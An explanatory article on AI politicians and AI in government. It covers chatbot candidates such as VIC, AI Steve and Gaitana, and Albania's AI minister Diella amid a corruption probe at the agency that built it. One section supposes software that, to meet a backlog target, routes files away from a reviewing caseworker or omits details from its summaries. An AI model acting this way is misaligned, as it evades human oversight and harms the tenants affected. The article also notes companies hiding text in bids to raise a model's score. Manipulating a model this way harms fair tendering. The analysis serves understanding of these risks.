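# AI politicians and the risk that machines in government treat people as dispensable

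## What is an AI politician, and what would it mean for one to judge humans dispensable?

An AI politician is software that people present as a candidate for political office or as an officeholder. Since 2017, developers in several countries have put forward chatbots as candidates, and in 2025 Albania gave a software system called Diella the title of minister. The philosopher Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, cites a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31% in Britain, 40% in the United States and more than 75% in China. These answers are hard to interpret because "replacing a politician" could mean anything from a talking avatar to a machine that nobody can overrule.

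AI politicians differ from deepfakes, which are fabricated videos or recordings that deceive people into thinking a real person said or did something they never did. An AI politician is openly software, and the problem it raises is who makes the decisions. Schneier on Security's *Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics* likewise separates deepfakes that misrepresent politicians from avatars that politicians choose for themselves and from AI candidates. One chapter described in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Yardımcı, covers both deepfakes and disinformation in campaigns and opaque government decisions in welfare, policing and immigration. Labels on fake videos would help against deepfakes, but not help a family whose benefits a program has cut off. Campaign chatbots are not AI politicians either. Vuković's *Chatbot politicians* points out that parties already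 use them as technical support, whereas developers build a chatbot politician specifically to run for office.

### Holding the title and making the decision

Suppose a housing minister must by law approve every eviction from public housing, and a software system reads each file and drafts the decision. In the first month the minister reads the drafts and changes some of them. A year later, with ninety files arriving every day, she signs them all. She still has nominal power, because she is the legal decision-maker and her signature makes the order valid. The software has effective power, because it determines what happens. We can tell the two apart by asking what would change the outcome. Here, changing the software would change which families lose their homes, but replacing the minister with someone equally busy would not.

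A system may also hold a high-ranking title while officials rewrite everything it produces, so an appointment like Diella's doesn't show who makes the decisions.

Even diligent ministers may end up deferring to an algorithm. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher Danaher describes people who become "mere implementers" of what an algorithm recommends. He adds that some systems rely on patterns too complex to explain to humans. An official who reviews such a system's output every day, with full authority to reject it, may still have no grounds for second-guessing it.

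### From avatar to algocracy

The systems that people call AI politicians, or that do a politician's work, differ greatly in effective power. A digital copy of a human politician has the least. In October 2026, Erion Veliaj, the mayor of Tirana, addressed the public through an AI-generated avatar while in detention awaiting trial, according to IBTimes UK's *Albanian Mayor Leads From Prison With Help From an AI Avatar* (2026). Such an avatar supplies a face and a voice, but any authority it has belongs to the politician it depicts.

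The next kind of AI politician is a candidate whose human proxy promises to follow the software. In 2018 a humanoid robot ran for mayor of Tama, in Tokyo, with its developer, Michihito Matsuda, as the proxy. According to Vuković, Matsuda said the robot would collect citizens' opinions and requests and turn them into policies that benefited most of the population. If the robot had won, its power would have depended on Matsuda's willingness to keep obeying it, and as its developer he could also have changed the software.

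AI advisers have no vote, but they are much closer to real decisions. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in making the role official. Its prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Council of Ministers from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*). In September 2026 the Cabinet approved 32 specialised AI advisers, which use an approved set of sources to assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item before the Cabinet and recommend what to do (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*). The same meeting approved a system for issuing Cabinet decisions with the support of agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Ministers keep the nominal power, but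 the announcement doesn't show how much effective power has moved to the advisers. To judge that, one would need to know how often ministers reject their recommendations.

Most advice from AI reaches politicians without any announcement. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) describes proposals to use AI to summarise large bodies of data, suggest policies and draft legislation. For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues trained a program to tell older parliamentary texts from AI-written versions of them, then ran it on recent texts. It flagged at least one paragraph in 15.5% of British written statements from the first months of 2026 and in 9.4% of Swedish motions from the 2025–26 session. Some of those are surely false alarms, since the same method flagged 2.4% of British statements from 2021, before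 the public had such tools. The rise is still large, and none of the texts disclosed any use of AI. Drafting a paragraph is far from making a decision, but voters cannot judge AI's influence on politicians if they don't know that politicians use it, and politicians are not always open about it. Donald Trump said that he uses AI but declined to say how, according to Han's *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026).

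Then there are systems that take binding decisions. Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate over military drones and applies it to tax enforcement:

- With a human in the loop, the software picks people to audit only when an official asks it to.
- With a human on the loop, it sifts the data constantly and issues recommendations, or even court summonses, which officials can decline to carry out.
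- With humans out of the loop, it does everything and nobody reviews the result.

His examples of automated administration include a system in Massachusetts that used facial recognition to revoke driving licences. It had no name, avatar or campaign. The programs with the most power over people's lives often look the least like politicians, so anyone who searched for AI politicians only by title would miss them.

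The most extreme case is algocracy, a political order in which algorithms rather than people make the binding decisions. Danaher uses the word more broadly, for any system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part, and he explicitly sets aside the scenario in which machines seize power to serve their own interests. He worries that citizens lose the ability to understand and influence decisions that bind them. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes the weight he puts on understanding, arguing that opacity makes a government illegitimate only through the breaches of duties and rights that result from it.

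Lechterman imagines the purest version, an "algocrat" that analyses everything humanity has digitised and then governs by its own judgments about justice and the common good. It has data on citizens' preferences but is not obliged to act on them. It decides which preferences are relevant to a decision and which are worth considering at all. Lechterman uses this thought experiment to ask what democracy is good for if a machine could get better results. In a later article, Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), he notes that few people have argued outright for handing government over to AI entirely.

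### Why the same model gives different answers

Most recent systems of this kind run on a large language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text. The model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. In training, a program first runs the model over an enormous body of writing and, after each prediction, adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. Then people or other models grade the model's answers, and the developer adjusts it to produce more of the kind that score well. After training, the model's answers depend mainly on the prompt, which is the text it is given at the start. The prompt contains the user's question and often standing instructions from whoever runs the service, which the user may never see.

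A quarrel in South Korea in October 2026 showed how much a chatbot's answer can depend on the wording of the question. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of two investigative and prosecution agencies to attend Cabinet meetings, and critics said this would compromise the agencies' independence. Lee replied by posting an answer from Google's chatbot, Gemini, which said the critics' claim contradicted the law, since the law places both agencies under the president. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that the opposition politician Kim Jae-won then asked Gemini whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and Gemini answered that it could create that perception. Another opposition lawmaker, Na Kyung-won, obtained what Edaily's *李 질문엔 “궤변”이라던 제미나이, 나경원이 물었더니* (2026) called the exact opposite of Lee's answer, and accused the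 president of getting "a biased answer through a biased question." The answers Lee and Kim received are compatible, since an arrangement can be lawful and still damage trust, but anyone who saw only one of them would have thought Gemini favored one side.

Training also affects how an AI politician behaves. Vuković recalls Tay, an earlier type of chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from conversation. Twitter users taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day. She also cites researchers who found that ChatGPT's answers to political questions were closest to the positions of the Greens in Germany and the Netherlands. So part of an AI politician's power lies with the people who train it and write its instructions. Lechterman makes the same objection to a proposal by the physicist César Hidalgo, who would give every citizen a personal AI agent and have the agents negotiate laws with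 one another. The experts who designed the agents would be the kingmakers, and the only legitimate way to authorise them would probably be a vote, which would bring back representatives.

The underlying problem is usually called alignment, the degree to which a system does what people want. This definition leaves open which people. The eviction software could do exactly what the minister wants and still be far from what tenants or voters want. One training method, Constitutional AI, grades the model's answers against a written list of principles, which at least lets people see what the model is trained to follow. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) examines whether this method could answer doubts about the legitimacy of AI authority, and what would change if the public, and not only a company, helped write the principles.

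Institutions, like AI systems, can be aligned or misaligned. A housing ministry is aligned to the extent that its decisions match what citizens want from it, and elections, courts, newspapers and the need for tax revenue all push it in that direction. Either kind of alignment can exist without the other. For example, a perfectly obedient AI makes a misaligned ministry more efficient at doing what its citizens don't want.

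### Undervalued, in the way, unneeded

People can be dispensable to a government in three senses. They may be undervalued (decisions give them too little weight), in the way (a system treats them as an obstacle), or unneeded (the state can function without them). Here, an AI "judges" people when its outputs and actions show a consistent pattern, whether or not it has opinions or feelings.

The eviction software's drafts might regularly accept a family's homelessness to recover a few hundred euros of unpaid rent. The software would then be giving the family's interests some weight, but too little. An investigator could show this by feeding the system many cases that differ only in what is at stake and working out its exchange rate, that is, how many units of one good it treats as worth one unit of another. The developer could correct this weighting by retraining the model or changing its instructions,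 or elected officials could set the trade-off themselves and check that the drafts follow it. Officials would not have that option with an algocrat, because deciding whose wishes count is part of its job.

Now suppose that the weights are fine but the ministry has told the system to clear its backlog by June. One caseworker keeps sending drafts back for review. The system begins routing files to her colleagues, or leaves out of its summaries the details that would make her stop and look. This can happen even if the system doesn't place a low value on her or the tenants, because her reviews keep it from meeting its target. It also needs no survival instinct, though Lechterman mentions the more dramatic fear that advanced AI will develop one and manipulate people. A test of how the model trades off lives against money would probably miss the behaviour, which appears only when someone can block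 a goal. To find it, testers have to give the system a task and see how it treats a person who has the power to stop it. The remedies are also different: narrow permissions, records that the system cannot edit, and an off switch that works without its cooperation.

The harm from either fault depends on the system's effective power. An avatar that undervalued tenants would embarrass the politician it depicts, but the same fault in software whose drafts the minister signs unread could make families homeless.

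People can become unneeded without any machine judging them to be. Governments have usually depended on their people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and that dependence gives people leverage, since rulers who ignore them risk an empty treasury or a strike. If machines do the work and generate the revenue, that leverage shrinks. This could happen even if every AI system in the government weighed people's interests correctly and obeyed every order to stop. Some researchers call the slow, society-wide version of this process gradual disempowerment. Examining a model would not reveal the loss of leverage, because the evidence is in where a state's money comes from, who does its work, and how governments have behaved when they did not depend on taxpayers. Retraining the model would not help either, so the remedies would have to be political, such as powers that citizens hold whether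 or not the state needs their labour.

Lechterman writes that algocracy assumes that "human agency is a dispensable feature of politics." This assumption is about people's participation, which a government could drop while still looking after them very well. An algocrat might give every tenant in the country a good home, but the tenants would keep those homes only as long as it judged that they should, and they would have no way to make it keep housing them.

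## Which AI candidates have stood for office, and how did they fare?

No AI is known to have won an election, and strictly speaking none has stood in one. Election officials have accepted only people as candidates, so every campaign that reached a ballot depended on a human who promised to act on a program's output. Many projects that newspapers called AI candidates never reached a ballot, and a few were artworks whose makers had no plan to govern.

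### The first projects, 2001–2023

The earliest was Wiktoria Cukt, a virtual candidate for president of Poland. Artists in Gdańsk created her and used their group's initials as her surname. Their "Citizen's Election Software" let internet users contribute her opinions and images, and the campaign's slogan was "Politicians are unnecessary." Histories usually date the campaign to 2001, but Poland elected its president in 2000 and only a parliament in 2001. Wiktoria was on neither ballot. The project was an artwork that criticized conventional politics and promoted direct democracy.

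In 2017, a technology group in Wellington announced SAM, a chatbot with a more practical purpose. It talked with New Zealanders over social media to find out what they wanted from politics. Nick Gerritsen was the group's spokesman, a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington worked on the design, and the software company Touch Tech helped build the platform. SAM's developers hoped to enter it in the 2020 general election, but Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, traced its last social media activity to March 2018. SAM never stood, so nobody had to decide who would sit in parliament for it.

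Alisa, the virtual assistant of the Russian technology company Yandex, was not on the ballot in Russia's 2018 presidential election. A YouTuber named Evgeny Rodionov organised a petition to have it put forward, and his website claimed that AI was "running for president." Kayser-Bril found no indication that he even tried to submit the candidacy, and the campaign looks like a publicity stunt. Later accounts often get the case badly wrong, and in some of them Alisa ran against Vladimir Putin and took a large share of the vote.

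Matsuda's robot campaign in Tama in April 2018 was the first of these campaigns to reach a real ballot. Matsuda, the legal candidate, came last of three with about 4,000 votes, or 9%. That is still the highest share of any campaign described here, though voters who disliked the other two candidates had no one else to vote for.

Denmark's Synthetic Party, founded in May 2022, was also an art project. Its founder, Asker Bryld Staunæs, is a philosopher and conceptual artist, and its figurehead was Leader Lars, an online chatbot that people could question. The artists said the party represented the roughly 20% of Danes who don't vote. They trained the chatbot on texts written by Danish fringe parties since 1970. Because those parties disagreed with one another, the chatbot's policies could also conflict, and its makers did not present it as objective. The party received no votes in the November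 2022 election because it failed to collect the roughly 20,000 declarations of support that a new party needed to take part. In 2025, as part of his doctoral research, Staunæs brought several of these projects together at an art gallery in Aarhus, where Matsuda, Gerritsen and one of the artists behind Wiktoria Cukt signed the closing resolution.

Andrew Gray, a lawyer, used AI much more modestly when he stood in a parliamentary by-election in northern England in 2023. His software, Polis, is a consultation tool, though he told the press that he was the first "AI-powered" candidate. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The program then groups people who vote alike and identifies statements the groups agree on. Gray would have read the results and voted in Parliament himself. He got 99 votes out of about 36,000, according to Kayser-Bril.

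### AI Steve

Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood as an independent in Brighton Pavilion at the British general election of July 2024. His campaign centred on AI Steve, a chatbot that held spoken conversations with residents. Neural Voice, a company Endacott chaired, had built it.

If a resident complained to AI Steve about rubbish collection, the software would record the conversation and combine it with similar ones into a policy proposal. Local volunteers, whom the campaign called validators, would then score the proposal, and if it won enough support it would become AI Steve's position. Endacott, who described himself as a conduit, would vote that way in Westminster.

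This design gives the AI less power than the name implies, since the validators can reject whatever it proposes. But they can't approve a proposal the software never wrote. The software groups thousands of remarks and selects which to turn into policy, and most of its effective power would have come from that step. The validators were also volunteers, and people who volunteer to score proposals may want quite different things from their neighbours. Legally, Endacott would have been the member of Parliament, and only his own promise would have bound him to the validators' scores.

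He came last with 179 votes, about 0.3%. His campaign also advertised his company's product, so it is hard to say how much of it was publicity rather than a plan to govern, though he had at least explained how he would vote.

Results like Gray's and Endacott's are weak evidence of what voters think about AI, because little-known independents usually do badly in British parliamentary elections whatever they promise. But the results show that the large minorities, and sometimes majorities, who tell pollsters they would replace politicians with AI don't automatically vote for an AI candidate when one stands.

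### VIC and the "meat avatars" of Cheyenne

Victor Miller, a library employee in Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor in 2024 on behalf of VIC, the Virtual Integrated Citizen, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. NewsNation's *Wyoming mayoral candidate doubles down on wanting AI to run city* reports that the idea came from a records request that the city refused, and that Miller supplied the chatbot with the city's ordinances. He called himself its "meat avatar." Popular Science's *AI candidates are running for office* quotes his promise that VIC would do "100% of the voting."

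The model would receive residents' emails and the papers for each meeting, and Miller would carry out whatever decision it produced, according to Straight Arrow News' *AI-assisted mayoral candidate in Wyoming sparks legal questions*. His best argument for this was the workload. In an interview published by the Powell Tribune, he said he had counted 422 pages of supporting documents for a single city council meeting and doubted that any official had read them all carefully. "They're scanning them," he said. "They're voting the best they can."

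Miller was probably right about the reading. But deciding on a rezoning, for instance, also means choosing which residents should bear its burdens, and a model that has read every page still has to make that choice. AI Steve's design left the choice to the validators, while VIC's had nobody between the model and the vote. That makes VIC closer to Lechterman's algocrat than any other candidate here. The chatbot's output was more cautious than its creator, though. When the same reporter asked whether AI was better suited to office than humans, VIC recommended a hybrid of the two.

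Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, urged the city clerk on June 10, 2024 to reject the application, arguing that a candidate had to be a "real person." Laramie County settled the matter on July 5 in a statement, *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024). Only a qualified elector can be a candidate in Wyoming, so Miller could run but VIC, which was not a registered voter, could not. The county still had to decide what name to print on the ballot, because the state may let candidates use the name by which they are generally known. The county could say that Miller was not generally known as VIC, because he had told so many interviewers that he and VIC were separate. Fortune (2024) reported that the ballot originally carried VIC's name and not Miller's, but according to the county's statement, the application listed Victor Miller.

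The ruling did not touch Miller's pledge. He could still run under his own name, win, and do everything that VIC recommended.

OpenAI had more direct power over the candidate than the county did. Moments before Miller sat down for an interview during the campaign, the company announced that it had closed his account, Fox News' *Wyoming mayor's race sees AI candidate curveball* reported. OpenAI said he had broken its rules on using its models to persuade voters. Miller said he still had access to VIC's technology. He had already told the Powell Tribune that, if necessary, he would switch to open-source models, which people can run without the developer's permission.

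Switching to another model would have kept a chatbot called VIC running, but it would not have been the same candidate. A different model given the same emails and the same 422 pages may well reach a different decision, so people who had questioned VIC before the switch would have learned little about how it would vote afterwards. If Miller had been mayor when OpenAI closed the account, he would have had to make decisions himself or pick a new model to make them. Either way, his acts as mayor would have had the same legal force. A supplier could therefore remove a city government's effective decision-maker without any vote or court order, while the elected mayor remained in office.

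Cheyenne never tested this, because Miller lost the primary on August 20. He received 327 of the 11,036 votes cast, according to GZERO Media, and finished fourth of six candidates. Only the top two advanced to the November election. He conceded the next day, Fox News reported.

He tried again in 2026, announcing on May 19 that he would run for the US Senate and his nephew Landon for Cheyenne's city council, as meat avatars for VIC. "It's about replacing politicians," he wrote in an email quoted in Y95 Country's *Cheyenne Man Blocked From Running as AI U.S. Senate Candidate*. "All of them, including the president." This time he filed simply as "Victor." Gray's office told him to resubmit the form under the rules on ballot names and to confirm that he was a qualified elector and not a bot. According to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026), he never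 did. On May 29 a federal judge refused to order the state to accept him while the case proceeded, finding that he was unlikely to win and had not suffered irreparable harm.

Miller carried on with the lawsuit. *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot* (McFarland, 2026) sets out the eleven claims in his complaint. One is that forcing him to add his surname compels speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Miller also says that, as far as he knows, no other Wyoming candidate in 2026 had to confirm in writing that they were a person. That may well be true, presumably because no other Senate candidate had promised to give the seat to a chatbot. The case was still open in early June, when *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (Uplinger, 2026) reported that Miller was defending the meat-avatar method and said he had a "bulletproof" solution.

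Landon Miller made the same promise as his uncle, to hand his decisions to the same software, but unlike his uncle he filed under his full name. By June he was on the city's official list as one of nine candidates for the Ward I seat. He was 19 when his uncle first announced the plan, and the news release, which KGAB quoted, said that he "doesn't care about politics." Wyoming's officials have twice kept VIC's name off the ballot, but they have not found a way to keep off candidates who promise to let it decide for them.

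### Gaitana

Unlike Wyoming, Colombia allowed an AI candidate's label on the ballot. In the congressional elections of March 8, 2026, voters could support a candidate called Gaitana by marking the letters "IA," the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence. Carlos Redondo, a mechatronics engineer from the Indigenous Zenú community, created the character, which has blue skin and a robotic voice and is named after a legendary Indigenous woman. Colombian law does not let non-humans register as candidates, so Redondo stood for the Senate and Luz Rincón, a sociologist, stood for the lower house. Ynetnews' *AI enters politics* described Gaitana as potentially the first AI bot to become a lawmaker.

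The software did less than its image implied. Natalia Aase, a co-founder, told Acosta (2026), in *‘Gaitana IA’*, that Gaitana "is not ChatGPT" and only organises what its users contribute. Zenú members aged 14 to 25 developed it to reproduce online their community's way of reaching agreement, in which men, women and young people discuss a subject around tables. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race*, members would debate a bill on the platform and then vote yes or no, and whichever side passed 50% would decide how Gaitana voted in Congress. Redondo would then in effect only relay the members' decisions. Aase, however, said that the people holding the seats would "decide the direction of the proposed laws," which would give the two humans considerable discretion.

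Aase argued that the system would resist corruption because at least 100 people had to approve a decision, and that nobody could manipulate a hundred strangers. But a company or party that wanted a particular result could sign up a hundred of its own supporters. The platform runs on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. This would protect votes after members cast them, but it would not show whether those members were typical of the people Gaitana claimed to represent.

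Gaitana did not win a seat. It received fewer than 3,000 votes, less than 2% of those cast for the Indigenous seat, Acosta reports. Its plan for governing was perhaps the most developed of all the projects here, and it also would have given the AI the least power to decide.

One campaign for the US presidency in 2028 has a very active AI but no plan to govern. Jenny Nicholson, a former advertising executive, joked to Anthropic's model Claude about a sticker reading "Claude for President." Within an hour the model had drafted campaign principles and built a website. It then emailed journalists, answered questions and published positions on abortion and gun control, and about 40 people joined an online group to discuss the campaign. Muir, in *The AI candidate running for the White House*, treats it as a thought experiment or performance piece, since the Constitution rules out such a president.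 He also noticed that the platform closely matched the liberal principles in the instructions that Nicholson gives her AI systems. Someone lost $7,000 on a cryptocurrency that appeared in the campaign's honour.

### Copies of politicians, and an adviser called ION

Some politicians have used the same technology to speak to the public through AI versions of themselves. In December 2023, Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, addressed an online rally from prison through an AI clone of his voice, using a script he had written. Millions of people watched. In August 2025, Mark Sewards, a Labour MP from West Yorkshire, released a chatbot version of himself for constituents to question. Neural Voice, the company behind AI Steve, built the chatbot.

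Neither copy had a vote, but Sewards delegated more to his chatbot than Khan did to his voice clone, because a chatbot composes its own answers instead of reading out what the politician wrote. It can give a constituent an assurance that the MP has never heard of and would not have made.

Romania's government gave an AI an advisory role in March 2023, well before the United Arab Emirates did. Prime Minister Nicolae Ciucă introduced ION, a mirror-like screen that could display words and a face, to his cabinet as an "honorary advisor." It was meant to analyse social media and messages from the public to show ministers what Romanians wanted. The New American's *Romanian Prime Minister Adds AI Advisor to Cabinet* raised a problem that Gaitana would also face three years later: a faction could send ION many messages expressing the same opinion and appear to be a majority. Kris Shrishak of the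 Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked how the system would prioritise messages and said the government should explain this to the public.

ION does not seem to have lasted long enough for any of this to matter. Ciucă had shown it off in a live conversation that later turned out to have been staged, according to Kayser-Bril. By early 2025, its official website had stopped responding.

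## What has Albania's AI minister actually decided?

No public record shows that Diella, Albania's AI minister, has decided any government contract, although Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed it to clean up contracting. Diella has lasted much longer than Romania's ION, but people use it to find public services and obtain documents. In November 2026, fourteen months after the appointment, Rama said work was about to start on the purchasing system in which Diella is supposed to have a role.

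### From help desk to cabinet

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) manages much of the state's digital infrastructure. In January 2025 it added Diella to e-Albania, the portal where people apply for public services. Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, was at first a text chatbot. A later version could speak and had an animated avatar in the traditional dress of Zadrima, a region in the north. The actor Anila Bisha provided the face and voice.

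Diella runs on OpenAI's large language models, which Microsoft supplies through its Azure cloud service, and AKSHI writes the workflows and scripts that guide its replies. Someone can ask for a birth certificate in everyday Albanian, for example. The model identifies the service they want, AKSHI's script directs them to it, and the portal's older software produces the certificate. By mid-2025, Diella had helped people get more than 36,000 documents and reach nearly 1,000 services. These figures don't show Diella making decisions, since the older software still generated the documents.

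Rama promoted the chatbot Diella to minister of state for artificial intelligence on September 11, 2025. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), it would oversee all public procurement, meaning everything that public bodies buy from private companies. Rama said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and that tenders, the competitions for public contracts, would be "100 percent free from corruption." In January 2026 he gave another reason for wanting a machine, saying that Albania was "a country of cousins," where it is hard to be completely fair.

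A week after the appointment, Rama played parliament a video of the avatar giving a speech that included the line "I'm not here to replace people, but to help them." Opposition members banged their fists on their desks and shouted over him, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Gazment Bardhi, who led the opposition Democratic Party's members, called Diella "a propaganda fantasy." Eighty-two members of Rama's Socialist Party then approved the new government, while the opposition kept protesting and did not vote. Because of the protest and the early vote, parliament did not hold its usual debate on the cabinet, which would have been the obvious time to ask Rama what the software would be allowed to do.

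In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning 83 AI assistants connected to Diella. Each Socialist member of parliament would get one, but opposition members would not. The plan deserves some suspicion because members of parliament are supposed to check the government, and these assistants would depend on a system that a government agency runs.

### Who answers for Diella

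Diella is not a minister in the ordinary legal sense. Under Albania's constitution, a minister must be eligible for election to parliament, which means being an adult citizen. President Bajram Begaj's decree avoided this problem by making Rama, whom it appointed prime minister, responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister. Software has no legal personhood in Albania, so a company that lost a contract through a faulty evaluation would have to complain to a public body run by people.

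Wyoming's officials kept VIC off the ballot, while Albania's government lists Diella among its ministers, but in both places the law recognises only the human. Diella therefore has a minister's title without a minister's legal authority. Control over the software is divided. OpenAI makes the underlying model, AKSHI writes Diella's instructions, and Rama can change Diella's duties or drop it.

In 2026 Bisha sued the government, alleging that it had used her likeness and voice without her permission to create the virtual cabinet member. She had provided both for e-Albania under an agreement that ran until December 2025. The government denies misusing her likeness, IntelliNews reports. A court will have to interpret the agreement, but her objection is easy to understand, because an actor who agrees to appear as a help desk assistant has not obviously agreed to represent a government in a parliamentary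 fight.

### Following a tender from start to finish

Most of what Rama promised for procurement is still a plan. At a presentation on November 17, 2026, he said the government was ready to begin work on a new electronic procurement system. According to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella would oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, and was "being prepared" to offer algorithms for every stage.

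In May 2026 the Central Purchasing Operator, an Albanian public body that buys for ministries, ran a tender for electronic entry and exit gates at the ports of Durrës and Saranda. Faktor.al's *SPAK zbarkon në KPP* (2026) reports no role for Diella in the tender, so it is an example of the system Diella is meant to improve.

Before inviting bids for gates like these, officials write a specification and set a maximum price. A dishonest official can ask for a feature that only a friend's product has. A language model could compare the draft specification with the products on the market and flag that only one manufacturer can meet it. It could also compare the maximum price with what other ports paid. But people still have to judge whether the port needs the feature and choose which past purchases the model uses for comparison. If corrupt officials overpaid for years, an inflated price would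 look normal next to past ones.

Companies then submit their bids, along with documents showing that they qualify. This is the most convincing part of Rama's plan. Diella would keep a virtual file on each business, drawing on more than 40 public registers, so that companies would no longer have to collect paperwork from several offices. If the software fetches a tax certificate itself, an official can't reject an unwelcome bidder for failing to enclose it. The same registers could show that two supposed rivals have the same owner, but not that two separately owned companies had agreed their prices in advance, or that a third had stayed away because someone threatened its director. Because the model reads the bids, a company could also hide text in its bid, invisible to human readers, to try to raise its score.

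Scoring seems the most natural job for a machine, because much of it is arithmetic. A common method combines price and quality:

Score = price weight × 100 × (lowest price ÷ this bidder's price) + quality weight × quality mark

Suppose one company offers to supply the gates for €6.3 million and gets 70 out of 100 for quality, while another asks €9.5 million and gets 95. If price counts for 70% of the score and quality for 30%, the cheaper company wins by 91 points to 75. If price counts for only 20%, the more expensive company wins by 89 to 76. An official who knew roughly what the companies would offer could therefore pick the winner by choosing the weights, even if software calculated the scores perfectly. The quality marks are also a matter of judgment, and a model that awarded them would use criteria that someone wrote for it.

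After the scoring, the buyer awards the contract. Software could record who approved the award and publish the reasons whenever an official departed from the ranking. That would make it riskier for officials to cancel a tender because they didn't want the winner. It would do less about problems after the contract is signed. A supplier can ask for extra money or deliver fewer gates than it promised, and someone has to go to the port to count them.

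Losing companies can appeal, and in the port tender the suspicion is about the appeal. Faktor.al reports that the Central Purchasing Operator chose two companies whose price was 37% below the ceiling. A losing company complained to the Public Procurement Commission, which hears such appeals, and the commission took the contract from the winners and gave it to the company that had complained. According to the report, the commission did not publish its decision and told the parties only verbally. Prosecutors reportedly came across the matter through wiretaps in another case and asked for the files. The report relies on unnamed sources, and nobody has proved wrongdoing. An appeals body may also have good reasons to reject a very low bid. But if the suspicion is right, even careful evaluation software would not have prevented the problem, because it would have picked the cheaper offer and people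 would then have overturned its choice.

### The case against Diella's makers

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) obtained restrictive measures against eight people, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The eight included director Mirlinda Karçanaj and her deputy at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. Prosecutors accuse the two of working with criminal intermediaries and people in law enforcement to control tenders and intimidate others, according to Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025).

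The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, later reported further allegations, which IntelliNews summarised in August 2026. Prosecutors say that officials rigged tenders in favour of a criminal group and took kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. The director and deputy director face charges of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and the owners of two technology companies also face charges. As of that report, prosecutors had not indicted any of them and the investigation was continuing. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

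The inquiry continued into the autumn. On October 12, 2026, Karçanaj spent more than three hours at the prosecutors' office, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*, which also mentions the arrest of a businessman in late August. By that visit she was no longer under house arrest, because the High Court had accepted her lawyers' appeal for a milder measure. She has to report to the judicial police twice a month and cannot leave the country. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* still described her as under investigation on November 3.

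When Diella reached its first anniversary as a minister, its makers were under investigation for the kind of corruption it was supposed to prevent, an irony noted in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). This alone proves little about the software, since an honest team can build a good system inside a corrupt agency, and prosecutors have not linked Diella's development to the scheme.

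The case does, however, expose the weakness in Rama's claim that a machine cannot be bribed. Diella itself can't take a bribe, but somebody who wants to buy a contract can bribe the people who write its instructions, choose its scoring weights or maintain the registers it relies on. AKSHI writes Diella's workflows, and if the charges against its former leaders are true, people at the top of the agency were corrupt while their staff were building Diella.

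After the arrests, some people asked whether developers could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption or feed it inaccurate data, according to Alfapress's account of a January 2026 *New York Times* report. Developers could do either, and a single dishonest instruction might affect every tender the system handled, whereas a bribed official can usually affect only the tenders they handle.

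But software has one advantage over a bribed official, because an auditor can run the same bids through it again with the companies' names removed and see whether the ranking changes. Nobody can do that with a human evaluator, who will remember the bids and has a reason to repeat the first answer. The test works only if the auditor has the exact version of the model and instructions that scored the original bids, and if AKSHI cannot alter the records first. The government says that people will be able to audit Diella's decisions, but it has yet to explain fully how Diella will oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews.

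The academic Andi Hoxhaj, whom Alfapress quotes, was more hopeful about what the arrests meant. He understood the scepticism but pointed out that the government had not interfered in the investigation of the agency and that the accusations had become public. That reflects well on Albania and on its human prosecutors, who found the alleged scheme with no reported help from Diella.

### Rama's defence, and a smaller promise

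In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on September 25, 2026, Rama answered the charge that he was handing power to a machine. He said Albania had created Diella to make public services easier to reach and the state more accountable, not to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. "No machine carries democratic legitimacy," he added, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), which reported the speech in Albanian. He said every decision that affects the public must still have a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer for it.

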